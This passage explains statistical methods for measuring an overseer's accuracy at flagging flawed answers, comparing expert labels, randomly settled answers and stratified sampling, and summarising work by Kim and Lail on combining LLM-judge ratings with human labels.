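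Establishing the truth for even a small sample of answers is far more informative. Suppose the evaluator picks 100 of the 400 answers at random and uses a time-consuming procedure, such as testing a program on many inputs, to determine whether each is flawed. If the overseer's true accuracy is 0.90, the share of correct verdicts in the sample will have a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100) = 0.03. The evaluator needs no prior on expert accuracy or p. If the procedure is wrong on at most 2% of the answers, its errors will shift the measured accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

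The expert labels still help, because they give some information about the 300 answers that nobody has settled. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for combining a cheap rating of every item with a costly rating of a random sample. With N items in total and n costly ratings, the combination is worth as much as

N ÷ (1 + (N ÷ n − 1)(1 − R²))

costly ratings, where R² is the share of the variation in the costly ratings that the cheap ones predict. Kim's cheap ratings come from a language model and the costly ones from human experts. If R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings are worth about 200 human ratings. The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot study.

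Kim treats the human ratings as the truth, so the method estimates the average rating that experts would give, including their mistakes. But the formula also works with expert labels as the cheap ratings and settled answers as the costly ones. In the running example, if the expert and the overseer err independently, with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90, their verdicts together predict about 40% of the variation in whether the overseer is right. The 100 settled answers then give as much precision as 143 would alone, and the standard error falls to 0.025.

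| Data | Standard deviation or standard error of overseer accuracy | Needs priors on e and p? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 answers with expert labels | 0.047 | Yes |
| 40,000 answers with expert labels | 0.042 | Yes |
| 100 settled answers, chosen at random | 0.030 | No |
| The same 100, combined with expert labels on all 400 | 0.025 | No |
| 25 settled answers from each pattern of verdicts, combined with the same labels | 0.021 | No |

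The last row comes from choosing which answers to settle. Kim shows that reviewers should spend more time on items where the cheap ratings predict badly. With 500 items on which R² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, the best split of human ratings between the groups needs 94 in total, while a poor split needs 195 for the same precision. The gain over sampling both groups at the same rate is much smaller, at most 13% in Kim's examples.

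In the running example, the best split is to settle 25 answers from each of the four patterns: both judges flag, only the expert flags, only the overseer flags, and both accept. The evaluator then weights each pattern's result by the number of answers with that pattern. This split includes relatively few of the 231 answers that both judges accepted, on the assumption that hardly any are flawed. If 20 of them are flawed, the standard error rises to about 0.037, slightly higher than it would be if the evaluator settled 100 answers at random and ignored the expert labels. An evaluator who suspects many shared mistakes should settle more of the answers that both judges accepted.

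The settled answers can also supply a beta prior for the next evaluation if the two sets of answers are comparable. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this may not always be the case.

When no costly procedure exists, the evaluator can only decide where to add expert labels. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates items on which experts really disagree from items on which an AI judge's estimate of expert opinion is uncertain. More labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. The paper tests this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Adding labels to the tenth of items with the most estimated uncertainty of the second kind removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed almost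 as much, at 14.3 units.

The judge's confidence was a poor measure of its accuracy. In a test with loaded dice, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 15 when its predictions were almost exact.

Lail's method is designed to predict the labels that a group of experts would give, which may differ from the truth. If the experts share a false belief, extra labels make these predictions more accurate without correcting the experts' mistakes. An evaluator who relies on the experts' labels still needs priors on e and p.
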